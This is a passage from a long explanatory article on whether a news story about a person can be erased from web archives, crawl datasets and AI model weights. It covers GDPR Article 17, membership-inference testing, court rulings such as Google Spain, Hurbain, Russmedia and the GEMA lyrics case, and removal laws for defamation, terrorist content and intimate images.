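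Even a 1% false positive rate is too high when few of the candidates were in the training data. If 200 of 100,000 tested documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. If half of the candidates had been in the training data, 79% of the flagged documents would be correct, but a searcher can seldom know the proportion.

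Banaei and colleagues raised the detection rate to 31.4% by allowing for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each kind of text. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were much easier to detect than scientific papers. Arrest reports are also short and formulaic, so they might be easier to detect too, but the experiment didn't include news.

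Repetition helps more. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. The man would have a better chance of detecting the arrest report if it survived on both mirrors and in several monthly releases, and deduplication missed some of the copies.

He would still lack most of what the researchers had. Nobody outside a company has a closely matched model to compare with its commercial one, and without any reference model the best method detected no more than 1.6% of the documents, barely better than guessing. The test also requires an exact copy of the text and the probability of every token, which a chatbot's ordinary answers do not include.

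The newspaper is in a stronger position because it can combine weak evidence from many articles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in training, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with the near-perfect reference and 87 with an earlier published version of the model. The comparison articles must be very similar to the suspected ones, because a model also gets better at predicting text that resembles its training data. When the researchers used StackExchange posts as the comparison for 13 scientific papers that were not in the model's training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

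A newspaper could perhaps use unpublished drafts for the comparison. If the test succeeded, the newspaper would have good evidence that the company had trained on its archive, but the man still wouldn't know whether the training data included the story about him.

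## How the right to erasure applies to archives, datasets and models

The EU's right to erasure grew out of a case in which the disputed web pages stayed online. In March 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency about two pages from 1998 on the website of *La Vanguardia*, a Catalan newspaper. The pages announced a property auction connected with his social security debts, a matter settled years before. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, or hide them from search engines, and he wanted Google to stop linking to them in searches for his name.

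The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper because a government ministry had ordered the announcement published to attract as many bidders as possible. It upheld the complaint against Google, which went to court. The case that reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) concerned only Google's duties.

In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine is a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Google therefore had duties separate from those of a newspaper, because a newspaper publishes one page about a person while a search engine gathers everything it can find under that person's name into a profile. Google had to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the newspaper kept the page up and had every right to publish it. The person did not have to show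 that the links caused harm. The court added that using accurate information can be lawful at first and become unlawful as the information loses its relevance.

The European Archives Group's *Guidance on data protection for archive services* (2018), written by representatives of the EU's national archives, says that anyone can still find the auction announcement by searching for something other than the person's name.

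The judges reasoned that people would get little protection if they first had to persuade every publisher to erase a page, since other sites can easily copy it and some publishers are outside the reach of EU law. Delisting addresses this problem when an employer searches Google for a person's name, but it doesn't affect software that reads a whole crawl archive without searching for a name.

### The grounds for erasure

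The GDPR, which the European Union (2016) adopted two years after the judgment, gives people a right to have the data itself erased. Article 17 lists six grounds, and a request needs only one. Suppose the newspaper in the invented case and the man it named are both in the EU.

| Ground in Article 17(1) | Does it fit the arrest report? |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose | Arguably, once prosecutors had dropped the charges |
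| The person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis | No, because he never gave consent |
| The person objects and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds | Yes, and this is probably his best argument |
| The controller has used the data unlawfully | Arguably, because the report concerns a criminal offence |
| EU or national law requires erasure | Only if a specific law or order applies |
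| An online service collected the data from a child | No |

The man can object to any controller that relies on its "legitimate interests", the usual legal basis for gathering web text, since nobody can ask everyone on the web for consent. He has to give reasons that relate to his own situation, such as the jobs he has lost. The controller must then stop using the data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override his interests. A dataset publisher would have to explain why it needs to keep using this particular news story, not just why news stories in general are useful for research.

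The argument about unlawful use rests on Article 10, which restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences. An organisation may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search results, the CJEU held that Article 10 covers reports of criminal proceedings even if the proceedings did not end in a conviction. A newspaper can rely on its country's rules for journalism, but a company that copied the report along with billions of other pages would need to point to a law that allowed it to process the data.

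Under the same judgment, search engines have to check a page only after someone complains about it. Dataset publishers would presumably ask for the same treatment, and it would be reasonable to grant it. They would still have to deal with the arrest report once the man wrote to them.

Article 17 has five exceptions. A controller can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also keep data that it needs for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, but only if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it.

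A controller normally has one month to answer an erasure request and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person how to complain to a regulator. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counted 205 violations that regulators had found in the GDPR's first five years. In 41% of them, the controller had misjudged whether the request was valid. Google still has people decide requests about its search results, and a decision takes six days on average.

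### Who has to tell the other holders

Two provisions are meant to extend an erasure to others who hold the data. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public and must erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased. Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The controller must also tell the person who those recipients are if asked.

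Both duties depend on a legal obligation to erase. The newspaper in the invented case took its story down in 2022 at the man's request, as a matter of editorial policy. If the exception for freedom of expression protected the story, Article 17 did not require the newspaper to erase it, and the newspaper had no duty to tell anyone else about the removal. Most of the newsroom programmes described earlier are also voluntary. A publisher can therefore remove a story on request without notifying the people who run archives or datasets that contain it.

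If the law instead required the newspaper to erase the report, the newspaper would have to write to the holders it could reasonably find, such as the Internet Archive, Common Crawl and the two mirrors. Its server logs might show which crawlers had fetched the page, although few newspapers would still have logs from 2018. It would not have to make sure that the holders acted on the message. Each holder would assess the request itself and might have an exception that the newspaper lacked.

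This works poorly for open downloads, as does the conditional standard that Garg and colleagues proposed. A dataset publisher that doesn't know who has its files can post a notice on the download page, but a company that downloaded them in 2023 has no reason to come back and read it.

Article 70 of the European Union's regulation tasks the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national regulators, with issuing guidelines on erasing such copies. The board's 2019 guidelines on search engines left Article 17(2) for a separate document. The CJEU has since placed further duties on some websites, ruling in *Russmedia* (2025) that an online marketplace must take measures against the copying of advertisements that contain sensitive data.

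### What a newspaper has to change

If the newspaper had refused the man's request, a court would have had to weigh his privacy against press freedom, as in the case of the Belgian doctor who had caused a fatal crash. The European Court of Human Rights decided that case, *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the GDPR, and the Belgian judges had relied on a general duty in their civil code not to cause harm through one's own fault. The reasoning is still the best guide to how far the GDPR's exception for freedom of expression protects a news archive.

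The twelve judges in the majority took the integrity of press archives as their guiding principle, so a court should order a change only where strictly necessary. A newspaper has to review an old story only when the person named in it makes a request. That person must also show serious harm, which Costeja González did not have to do when he asked for links to be removed.

The doctor met this test. The majority did not consider the crash, though tragic, to be among the offences whose significance does not fade with time. The first request came sixteen years after the article. Nobody else had covered the crash, the doctor was not a public figure, and the archive was free to read. The article had become a "virtual criminal record" for someone whose official record was clear. Voorhoof (2023) writes in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Hurbain v. Belgium* that this was the first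 time the court had approved a change to a lawful news article in an online archive.

Carlo Ranzoni, writing for the five dissenting judges, argued that search engines had caused the problem and should be the first to deal with it. The dissenters thought a court should order an article altered only as a last resort, and should refuse if a milder measure, such as delisting, would protect the person. Ranzoni gave little weight to the passage of time, because an unknown person can later become prominent, and no weight to the surviving printed copies, because many newspapers now publish only online. The dissenters also feared that editors would agree to weak requests to avoid the cost of going to court, or would leave names out of new stories.

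On delisting, the majority gave a practical answer: the newspaper's owner had written to Google three times about the article and said it received no reply. The publisher had also opposed asking search engines to exclude the page, saying this could cause technical problems, but later suggested it in Strasbourg as a milder alternative.

The choice of remedy matters more once crawlers collect the text for training. Replacing the doctor's name with an X keeps the name out of later captures of that page. Delisting does less damage to the archive as a historical record, but later crawlers can still copy the name.

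Even the newspaper's own copies were hard to track down. Its lawyer told the European Court of Human Rights that the newspaper had removed the name from its public and internal archives. The Belgian government and the doctor replied that the full version was still accessible in late 2021, seven years after the appeal court's order.

The man in the invented case would be in a stronger position than the doctor in one respect, because no court convicted him. The newspaper's story about him is also incomplete without the news that prosecutors dropped the charges. But only four years had passed by 2022, and a court might have accepted a note at the top of the page. The newspaper did more than *Hurbain* would have required by deleting the whole story.

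### Can a US web archive use the archiving exception?

The Internet Archive and Common Crawl are both based in the United States. The GDPR applies to organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Europeans use the Wayback Machine every day, but a website's owner does not fall under the regulation merely because people in Europe can open the site. Google was easier to bring under EU data protection law because it had a Spanish subsidiary that sold advertisements. A regulator could try to bring a case against either organisation, but it might struggle to enforce an order in the United States.

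If the GDPR does apply, the Internet Archive's obvious defence is that it archives in the public interest. *Recital 158 Processing for Archiving Purposes*, an explanatory note in the regulation, describes the bodies that do this as having a legal obligation under EU or national law to acquire, preserve and provide access to records. The European Archives Group concludes that the exception depends on an institution's legal mission, not on what it collects, and that a ministerial decree can be enough to establish that mission without an act of parliament. France's national library would qualify easily because it collects French websites under a legal deposit law. On this reading, the Internet Archive would not qualify because it chose its own mission.

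Which archives qualify is open to argument, because recitals help judges interpret a law but are not binding rules, and Article 17 itself mentions only "archiving purposes in the public interest". British guidance quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* interprets the same recital much more generously, as likely to cover a wide range of private, community and charitable archives. The European Archives Group's guidance isn't binding either, and it gives bodies with no legal obligation another option, the exception for historical research.

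Under either route, the exception applies only if erasure would seriously impair the archive's purpose, and removing one local arrest report from a trillion pages would not. The European Archives Group avoids this problem by treating the archive as a whole. It argues that an institution with a duty to keep complete records can't do its job if it must erase names on request. That argument is convincing for police files, which archivists have used to compensate victims of past regimes. It is weaker for the Wayback Machine, which has excluded thousands of sites at their owners' request and still works.

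Article 89 also requires safeguards in return for the exception. National archives select a small share of the records they are offered and keep sensitive ones closed for decades. In Italy, records about a person's health or sex life stay closed for 70 years. The Wayback Machine, by contrast, collects as much as it can and may show a capture to the public soon after making it. Its main safeguard is an accidental one, which is that readers usually need to know a page's address and can't search the captures for a person's name.

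Hiding the capture may be a sensible compromise. The European Archives Group tells archivists that storing personal data is different from giving access to it, and suggests keeping some documents out of search engines. Article 18 of the GDPR offers a similar remedy called restriction, where a controller keeps the data but mostly stops using it. Excluding a page from the Wayback Machine probably has much the same effect. If the law let the man request an exclusion himself, he would no longer need the newspaper to request it for him.

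The Internet Archive could also rely on freedom of expression and information. *Hurbain* supports this argument only partly, because the majority based the protection of archives on the work of the press. A web archive has a good claim to similar protection when it preserves a politician's deleted statement, but the claim is harder to make when it preserves a report of a private person's arrest that the newspaper itself chose to withdraw.

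### Crawl archives and derived datasets

Common Crawl would find the archiving exception even harder to use. The GDPR lets archives keep personal data longer than usual if they process it "solely" for archiving, research or statistics. Common Crawl offers its files to everyone, and AI companies use them to build commercial products. Common Crawl could argue that it supports scientific research, which the regulation's recitals define broadly enough to include privately funded work. Even so, deleting one arrest report would harm few research projects.

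Common Crawl has mainly argued against removal by saying that its files are difficult to edit, but Article 17 has no exception for that. The article mentions available technology and cost only in its second paragraph, where they limit the effort a controller must make to inform other controllers. A controller that has to erase data from its own files can't refuse because it chose a storage system that makes erasure difficult. Regulators have to act proportionately, so a regulator might accept a plan to process requests in batches.

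Makers of derived datasets may not be able to find the person in their data. Under Article 11, a controller doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify someone, and most of the rights in the regulation don't apply if it can show that it can't identify them. The rights apply again if the person supplies the missing information, which for the arrest report could be the old URL or a distinctive sentence. If the man has already found the report with a phrase search, he can send the publisher its exact location, and the publisher can hardly claim not to know which text he means.

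Clearview AI, an American company, had no such pointer. It built a facial recognition system from billions of internet photos that it had not labelled by person, so it could not find all the photos of someone who asked for erasure. Several regulators fined it in 2022. Sun and colleagues attribute the fines to this inability, although the regulators also objected to how the company had collected the photos. Web text is easier to search than faces, but when a name is common, it is still hard to tell which documents are about the person asking. A publisher that erased every document containing the name John Smith would also remove documents about many other people.

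If the man's request succeeded, the publisher would remove the report from the current version of the dataset and post a notice for those who had downloaded earlier versions. Each downloader would be a controller in its own right, and the man would have to make a separate request to any that ignored the notice.

### Developers and their private copies

Zhang and colleagues argue that a company that trains a model on the arrest report is also a controller. They compare language models with search engines. Both take material from the web, people use both to look things up, and the companies that run them do not share the interests of the newspaper that first published the story. A language model predicts words rather than indexing pages, but it can still make information about a person easier to obtain, which was the CJEU's main concern about Google. Companies have called their chatbots "experiments"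 or "research previews", but Zhang and colleagues do not think such labels turn a commercial product into research.

The GDPR lets the man ask about data that he cannot search. Under Article 15, a controller must tell him whether it is processing data about him, give him a copy, and disclose what it knows about the source. A developer should also tell people that it has collected their data from elsewhere, but Article 14 exempts it if contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, and it can usually offer only a public notice. He therefore has to guess which companies to ask. Each can reply that it can't identify him, until he sends the URL or a sentence from the story.

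The developer's stored text is an ordinary set of files, and nobody seriously disputes that the right to erasure covers it. If the developer deletes the report from those files, it will not train its next model on the report. Whether the man can also demand a change to an existing model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

### Do model weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data in the legal sense. Training splits text into tokens and records how they relate to each other as a very large set of numbers. The authority reasoned that no token contains information about a particular person, and that the weights contain no entry for a person that someone could look up. It knew that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but it did not think this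 proved that they store personal data, partly because extracting such passages can take disproportionate effort.

On this view, storing a model on a server does not count as processing personal data. The man could ask the developer to delete the report from its training files, and he could object if a chatbot produced his name, but he would have no right to have the weights changed. Someone else could lawfully use a model even if the company that trained it had done so unlawfully.

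The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It refused to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case, and a developer that claims anonymity must support the claim with documents and tests. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or that ordinary questions would reveal such data. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else could reasonably be expected to use.

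This test is better because it depends on what a model does. The Hamburg argument would also mean that a compressed file holds no text, because the file contains no readable words, but people accept that it holds whatever a program can recover from it. However, a model can reproduce one passage almost perfectly and nothing recognisable from another, so the answer can differ between passages in its training text.

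The EDPB's test applies to a whole model, so a model that reproduces a stranger's home address might count as containing personal data even if no one could recover any trace of the arrest report. The man would still have to show that the model held something about him, and the developer would have to find a way to remove it. Sun and colleagues found no general or efficient method for making a model forget selected data. The EDPB suggested that developers let people report memorised data and then try unlearning. It also accepted that a regulator could, as a last resort, order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model.

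Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, expect developers to argue that erasure from a model is technically impossible, or that training serves the public interest and free expression. The first argument has no more basis in Article 17 than Common Crawl's argument about cost. The second has some force for a model as a whole, since Article 17 protects expression and research, but little for one private person's name. Complaints about what chatbots say about people avoid part of this dispute, because an answer that names someone is personal data however the model produced it.

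### What the song lyrics case adds

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a similar question under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT produce large parts of the lyrics. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the words existed in the weights only as probabilities, because a user could make them readable again. It also held that OpenAI could not rely on Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them but not keeping them in a model.

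The ruling undermines the argument that a model holds only statistics. If the words of a song can be in the weights, so can a sentence saying that police arrested a man for breaking into a shop. Much like the EDPB, the court also asked what a user can get out of the model with ordinary effort.

A copyright ruling on song lyrics doesn't settle whether a man named in a newspaper's arrest report has a right to erasure. Copyright law covers copies of a work, while data protection law covers information about an identifiable person. A model that gave the man's name and offence in new words would probably not infringe the newspaper's copyright, but it would still reveal personal data. Famous lyrics also appear on thousands of web pages, so a model has many chances to learn them, while a local arrest report might appear in the training data five times. A court could easily find that a model had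 memorised the lyrics but not the report.

The Munich decision was also only a first-instance judgment, and courts elsewhere have ruled differently. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London decided that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photos used to train it, because its weights did not store them. The difference may be partly due to the evidence, as GEMA could show the judges that the chatbot reproduced its lyrics almost word for word.

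### Changes proposed in the EU

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to the EU's digital laws. *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the proposed changes on a copy of the GDPR. One new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, but would also give people an unconditional right to object. This would clearly improve the man's position, because a developer could no longer answer his objection by claiming compelling grounds.

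Another amendment dealt with especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in a training set or model despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found, but if removal took disproportionate effort, it could instead prevent the model from revealing the data. This would be the first time the text of the GDPR allowed blocking an answer instead of erasing the data. Data about criminal offences falls under a separate article, so the rule would not cover the arrest report.

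The draft also narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. A dataset publisher might use this to argue that the billions of pages it holds aren't personal data for it, but that argument should fail for a news story that gives a man's full name.

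When the EDPB issued its opinion on AI models, it said it was also preparing guidelines on web scraping. In 2025 it coordinated an inquiry by 32 data protection authorities into how organisations handle erasure requests.

### The United States and California's AB 1008

The United States has no federal right to be forgotten. Some states let people ask companies to delete their data, but Higa and colleagues write that these laws generally do not cover AI models. California became the first state to address the question in September 2024 with AB 1008, which amended the state's main privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems that can output it.

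California's legislature thus rejected the Hamburg position. A company there can't avoid a deletion request merely by saying that a model contains numbers rather than records. The law's wording also resembles the EDPB's test, since both depend on what a system can output. Higa and colleagues question whether the law covers training data and how well the state will enforce it.

The man in the invented case would gain very little from AB 1008 if he lived in California. The privacy act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the developer got the arrest report from the web. The act also excludes information that a business reasonably believes to be lawfully available from widely distributed media, which would include most newspaper stories. It applies only to for-profit businesses, so he could not use it against the Internet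 Archive or Common Crawl. AB 1008 is more useful to someone who typed a medical history into a chatbot and later found that the company had trained a model on the conversation.

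## How removal duties for defamatory, terrorist and intimate material treat copies

An organisation usually has a month to answer a GDPR erasure request, but some laws on defamation, terrorist propaganda and intimate images give a website only two days or even one hour to act. Most of these laws were written mainly for the site that first showed the material, and they vary in how far they cover copies elsewhere.

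### The Russmedia advertisement

On 1 August 2018 someone posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classified ads site owned by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained. By then other sites had republished it unchanged, naming Publi24 as the source, and their copies stayed online, according to a case summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026).

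The woman sued Russmedia. One Romanian court awarded her damages, but a second held that the company was merely a host. Under the EU's e-commerce directive, a host was not liable for a user's post if it acted quickly once it knew the post was illegal. A third court asked the CJEU whether that protection also covered claims under the GDPR.

In December 2025 the CJEU ruled that it did not. The court treated Russmedia and the unknown advertiser as joint controllers, because the company published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and decided how they appeared. Claims about a person's sex life are sensitive data under the GDPR even if they are false. Russmedia therefore had to identify advertisements containing such data before publishing them and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If neither was true, it had to refuse the advertisement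 unless another GDPR exception applied, which is rare.

The company also had to take security measures to prevent advertisements containing sensitive data from being copied and unlawfully published on other websites. The judges reasoned that the right to erasure does little for someone who has lost control of their data, because getting every copy deleted may be impossible. This duty applies to the source while the advertisement is still online and does not require the source to retrieve copies later.

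Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, points out that a site can defend itself against liability for later copies by showing that its measures were appropriate. The court did not explain which measures would be enough, or how much of the harm from later copies the first site must pay for.

### Can a website prevent copying?

Korpisaari thinks it is probably impossible to design a site that prevents all republication. A site can require visitors to log in, limit how many pages they request, and block known crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, but a copycat site can disguise its crawler as an ordinary browser, and a person can take a screenshot. Russmedia's duty may therefore do more to keep advertisements out of crawl archives than off the kind of site that republished this advertisement.

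Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, reads the judgment as requiring sites to prevent scraping only as far as possible, and agrees that nobody yet knows what this means in practice. Woods adds that UK courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it.

It is unclear how the false advertisement spread. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) reports a dispute at the hearing over whether Publi24 had sent it to other sites or they had taken it themselves. Michael FitzGerald writes in *Judicial De-Simplification* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the evidence never supported the suggestion that Russmedia was involved. A company can easily stop sending advertisements to its partners, but it has much less control over sites that copy them on their own.

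Keller, a former Google lawyer, also objects that platforms normally spread posts. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €40 million for denying researchers access to its API and trying to stop them from scraping the site. A platform could therefore be penalized either for blocking copying or for allowing it. Regulators could reduce the conflict by distinguishing researchers from copycat sites, but a platform's software would still have to tell them apart. Connected Places, a site about open social networks, describes a more basic conflict for services such as Mastodon, which work by sending each post to other servers.

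In *CJEU’s Russmedia decision*, the law firm Bird & Bird questioned whether small companies and sites with many advertisements could carry out the duties at all. Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) declared that nobody could now legally run a site for user content in the EU. That is an exaggeration, because the ruling concerned sensitive data and the court said that appropriate measures depend on the context and the risk. But the limit to sensitive data helps sites less than it seems to. Keller (2026) explains in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts* that a site can find the sensitive posts only by checking the others too.

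The *Russmedia* ruling would not help the man in the invented case much, because criminal allegations are not among the sensitive data at issue in it. Nobody in *Russmedia* appears to have raised the GDPR's exemptions for journalism.

### Defamation in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person harmed by a false accusation can sue its author, but usually not the site that hosts it, even if the site ignored a complaint.

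This protection extends to copies. In *Parker v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a defamation claim over Google's archive of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The same year, in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, California's Supreme Court ruled that the protection also covered a woman who had reposted someone else's article. An American archive or mirror that republishes a page unchanged therefore has a strong defence, even if the source has deleted the page. An operator that adds its own false headline can be liable for that headline.

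Winning a case against the person who wrote a defamatory post does not guarantee that the site hosting it must remove it. A court order normally binds the people who were sued, their agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had an order telling the people who wrote defamatory posts to remove them, but the writers did not respond and the complaints site Ripoff Report refused to act. A federal appeals court declined to enforce the order against the site because leaving the posts up did not amount to helping the writers. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 prevented a judge from ordering Yelp to remove a customer's reviews, although the judge had already ruled against the customer.

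An order against the author can still be useful. Some hosts remove material voluntarily when they see such an order. A judge could perhaps also order an author who controlled the site or account to send the Internet Archive an exclusion request.

The man named in the arrest report would have no defamation claim in an American court, because the report was true. After Connecticut dropped the charges against a woman, state law erased her arrest record and allowed her to swear that she had never been arrested. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), a federal appeals court held that local news stories about her arrest were still accurate and that she could not sue over them.

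### Defamation orders in England and the EU

In England a person normally has one year to sue for defamation. Until the Defamation Act 2013 came into force, a new one-year period could start each time someone read an old article. That rule dated from 1849, when the Duke of Brunswick successfully sued over a 17-year-old newspaper after sending a servant to buy a back copy.

Under the act's single-publication rule, the one-year limit for suing runs from the day a publisher first makes a statement available to the public. The limit does not restart if the publisher leaves the article online or publishes substantially the same statement again, unless it does so in a materially different way. Moving an obscure old story to the home page might count as materially different.

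The rule protects only the publisher that made the earlier publication. If a newspaper publishes a false story about someone in 2018 and a mirror copies it in 2021, the year for suing the mirror starts in 2021. That person could be too late to sue the newspaper but still have time to sue the mirror. A web archive that first shows a capture years after the original article is in much the same position as the mirror. However, English courts will hear a claim against someone who is not an author, editor or publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those.

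The Defamation Act also deals with the problem in *Blockowicz*. Once someone has won a defamation case, the court can order the operator of any website carrying the statement to remove it. It can also order a person who was not the author, editor or publisher to stop distributing material that contains it. An English judgment against an author can therefore lead to an order against an archive, provided the claimant knows the archive has a copy.

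Enforcing the order in California, where the Internet Archive is based, would be harder. The SPEECH Act, a US law from 2010, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against a website if Section 230 would have protected the site.

EU courts can order a host to look for copies on its own service. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the CJEU allowed national courts to require the removal of identical posts and of posts with an equivalent meaning. An order can cover equivalent posts only if the host can recognise them without making its own legal assessment. Such an order covers reposts on Facebook but not a copy on another website, which would require a separate order against that website's operator.

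### Terrorist material and the one-hour rule

The EU's law on terrorist content, *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), has applied since June 2022. It lets an authority in any member state order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour. The definition includes incitement to terrorism, recruitment and instructions for making weapons for an attack. Penalties for systematic failures to comply can reach 4% of a company's turnover, according to the Council of the EU. The EU Monitor reports that authorities in six countries had issued at least 349 orders by the end of 2023, and that most led to swift removal.

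Each order must give the exact URL, so an authority that finds the same video at another address has to send another order. A company that has received two or more final orders in a year may have to take wider measures to protect its service. It can choose to search for new uploads of the same material, but the regulation does not require it to use automated tools.

Whether a removal order can apply to an archived copy depends on how the archive got it. The regulation covers services that store information provided by a user at that user's request. This appears to include the Internet Archive's collection of uploaded books, recordings and videos. It does not include pages captured by the Archive's crawler, because the site's owner never asked the Archive to store them. Save Page Now is harder to classify, since a visitor requests the capture but supplies only an address. According to the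 recitals, the request must come directly from the content provider, which suggests that the regulation does not cover these captures either. An authority could therefore order a forum to delete a manifesto within an hour but have no power under the regulation to order the removal of the Wayback Machine's copy.

The regulation does not treat material published for journalism, research or education as terrorist content. An archive could invoke this exception, but the authority would look at the true purpose of making the particular item public.

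### The mistaken notices of 2019

While the EU was still debating the one-hour rule, the Internet Archive received a series of notices that wrongly identified at least 550 of its URLs as terrorist propaganda. The Internet Archive's *Official EU Agencies Falsely Report More Than 550 Archive.org URLs* (2019) first attributed the notices to Europol, the EU's police agency, but was later corrected. A French police unit had sent them through Europol's system, which gave them a Europol email address.

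According to TeleRead (2019), the listed pages included the main collections of Project Gutenberg, which offers free copies of old books, and of Grateful Dead concert recordings. A commenter on the Archive's post found a paper about sharing radio frequencies on the list and suggested that software had confused the paper's abbreviation AQPA with al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. A separate French notice demanded the removal of a commentary on the Quran within 24 hours and threatened to have the site blocked.

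The Archive argued that no human could review such lists in an hour, so it would have to remove everything automatically and check afterwards. The final regulation partly addresses this concern. Most of the 2019 notices were referrals, which a host can assess under its own rules and decline. A binding order must explain why the material is terrorist content. If the order comes from another member state, the host has 48 hours to request a review, and the reviewing authority then has 72 hours to decide. But the host must remove the item first, so a mistaken order could keep a book offline for about five days.

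### Shared hash lists

Large platforms use hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files, to identify copies of terrorist videos. Investigators also used hashes to find abuse images in LAION-5B. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members share a database of hashes. When one company identifies a propaganda video, it can add the hash without sharing the video. The other members compare new uploads with the database, and each decides how to handle a match.

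Uploaders get around hash matching by editing the video. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook shared hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the footage. A perceptual hash still matches a copy with small changes, but a heavily cropped copy or a recording of someone else's screen may need a new hash.

A hash also contains no information about why someone posted a video. The same footage of an execution could appear on a terrorist group's channel and in a collection made by human rights investigators, and both copies could match the same hash. If one company adds the hash after seeing only the terrorist group's copy, other companies might remove the investigators' copy too.

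### Keeping evidence of atrocities

In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on videos of killings posted on social media. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that about 11% of the online posts and videos it had cited as evidence of abuses since 2007 were no longer available. Investigators cannot easily ask for a video that a platform's software removed before anyone saw it, because they may never learn that it existed.

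The EU regulation requires hosts to keep removed terrorist content for six months and allows a longer period only while an appeal is in progress. Hosts may use the content only for complaints and appeals or for preventing, investigating and prosecuting terrorist offences. The stored copies are a poor substitute for an evidence archive, because war crimes cases often begin years after the events and a researcher documenting an attack on a hospital has no right to see the copies.

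Groups such as the Syrian Archive therefore save videos independently, before platforms delete them. Their work depends on the same kind of copying that left the false advertisement online, but investigators do not need to make every copy public. Human Rights Watch has proposed an independent body that would preserve removed material and control who could see it. The need for evidence is a good reason to keep a copy in restricted storage, with a record of its source, but it does little to justify leaving the video in a bulk download for anyone who wants to train a model.

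### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. Its ban on knowingly publishing them took effect in May 2025, and its duties for platforms followed on 19 May 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A platform must provide a way to request removal. It must remove the image and any "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

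The law does not define "identical". A computer can reliably detect exact copies of a file, but cropping or reformatting a copy produces a different file. Perceptual hashing would catch many of these, though a platform could argue that they are not identical and that it need not search for them. The word "known" also limits the duty, since a platform may not know about a copy that another user posted under a different title.

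The duty covers only the copies on each platform's own service, so a woman whose photo appears on five sites must send five requests. StopNCII.org, a free service run by a British charity, avoids some of this work. It computes a hash of the image on the person's own device and sends the hash to participating companies, which can then look for the image. Sites that specialise in such images are unlikely to take part.

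Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the act covers websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content. The act may not cover the Wayback Machine, because its crawler, rather than its users, collects most of the captures. If the act does not apply, the Internet Archive has no 48-hour deadline for removing a capture. The operator of a mirror that copies its pages from other sites could make the same argument, unless the mirror regularly publishes intimate images without consent as part of its business, because the act also covers such sites.

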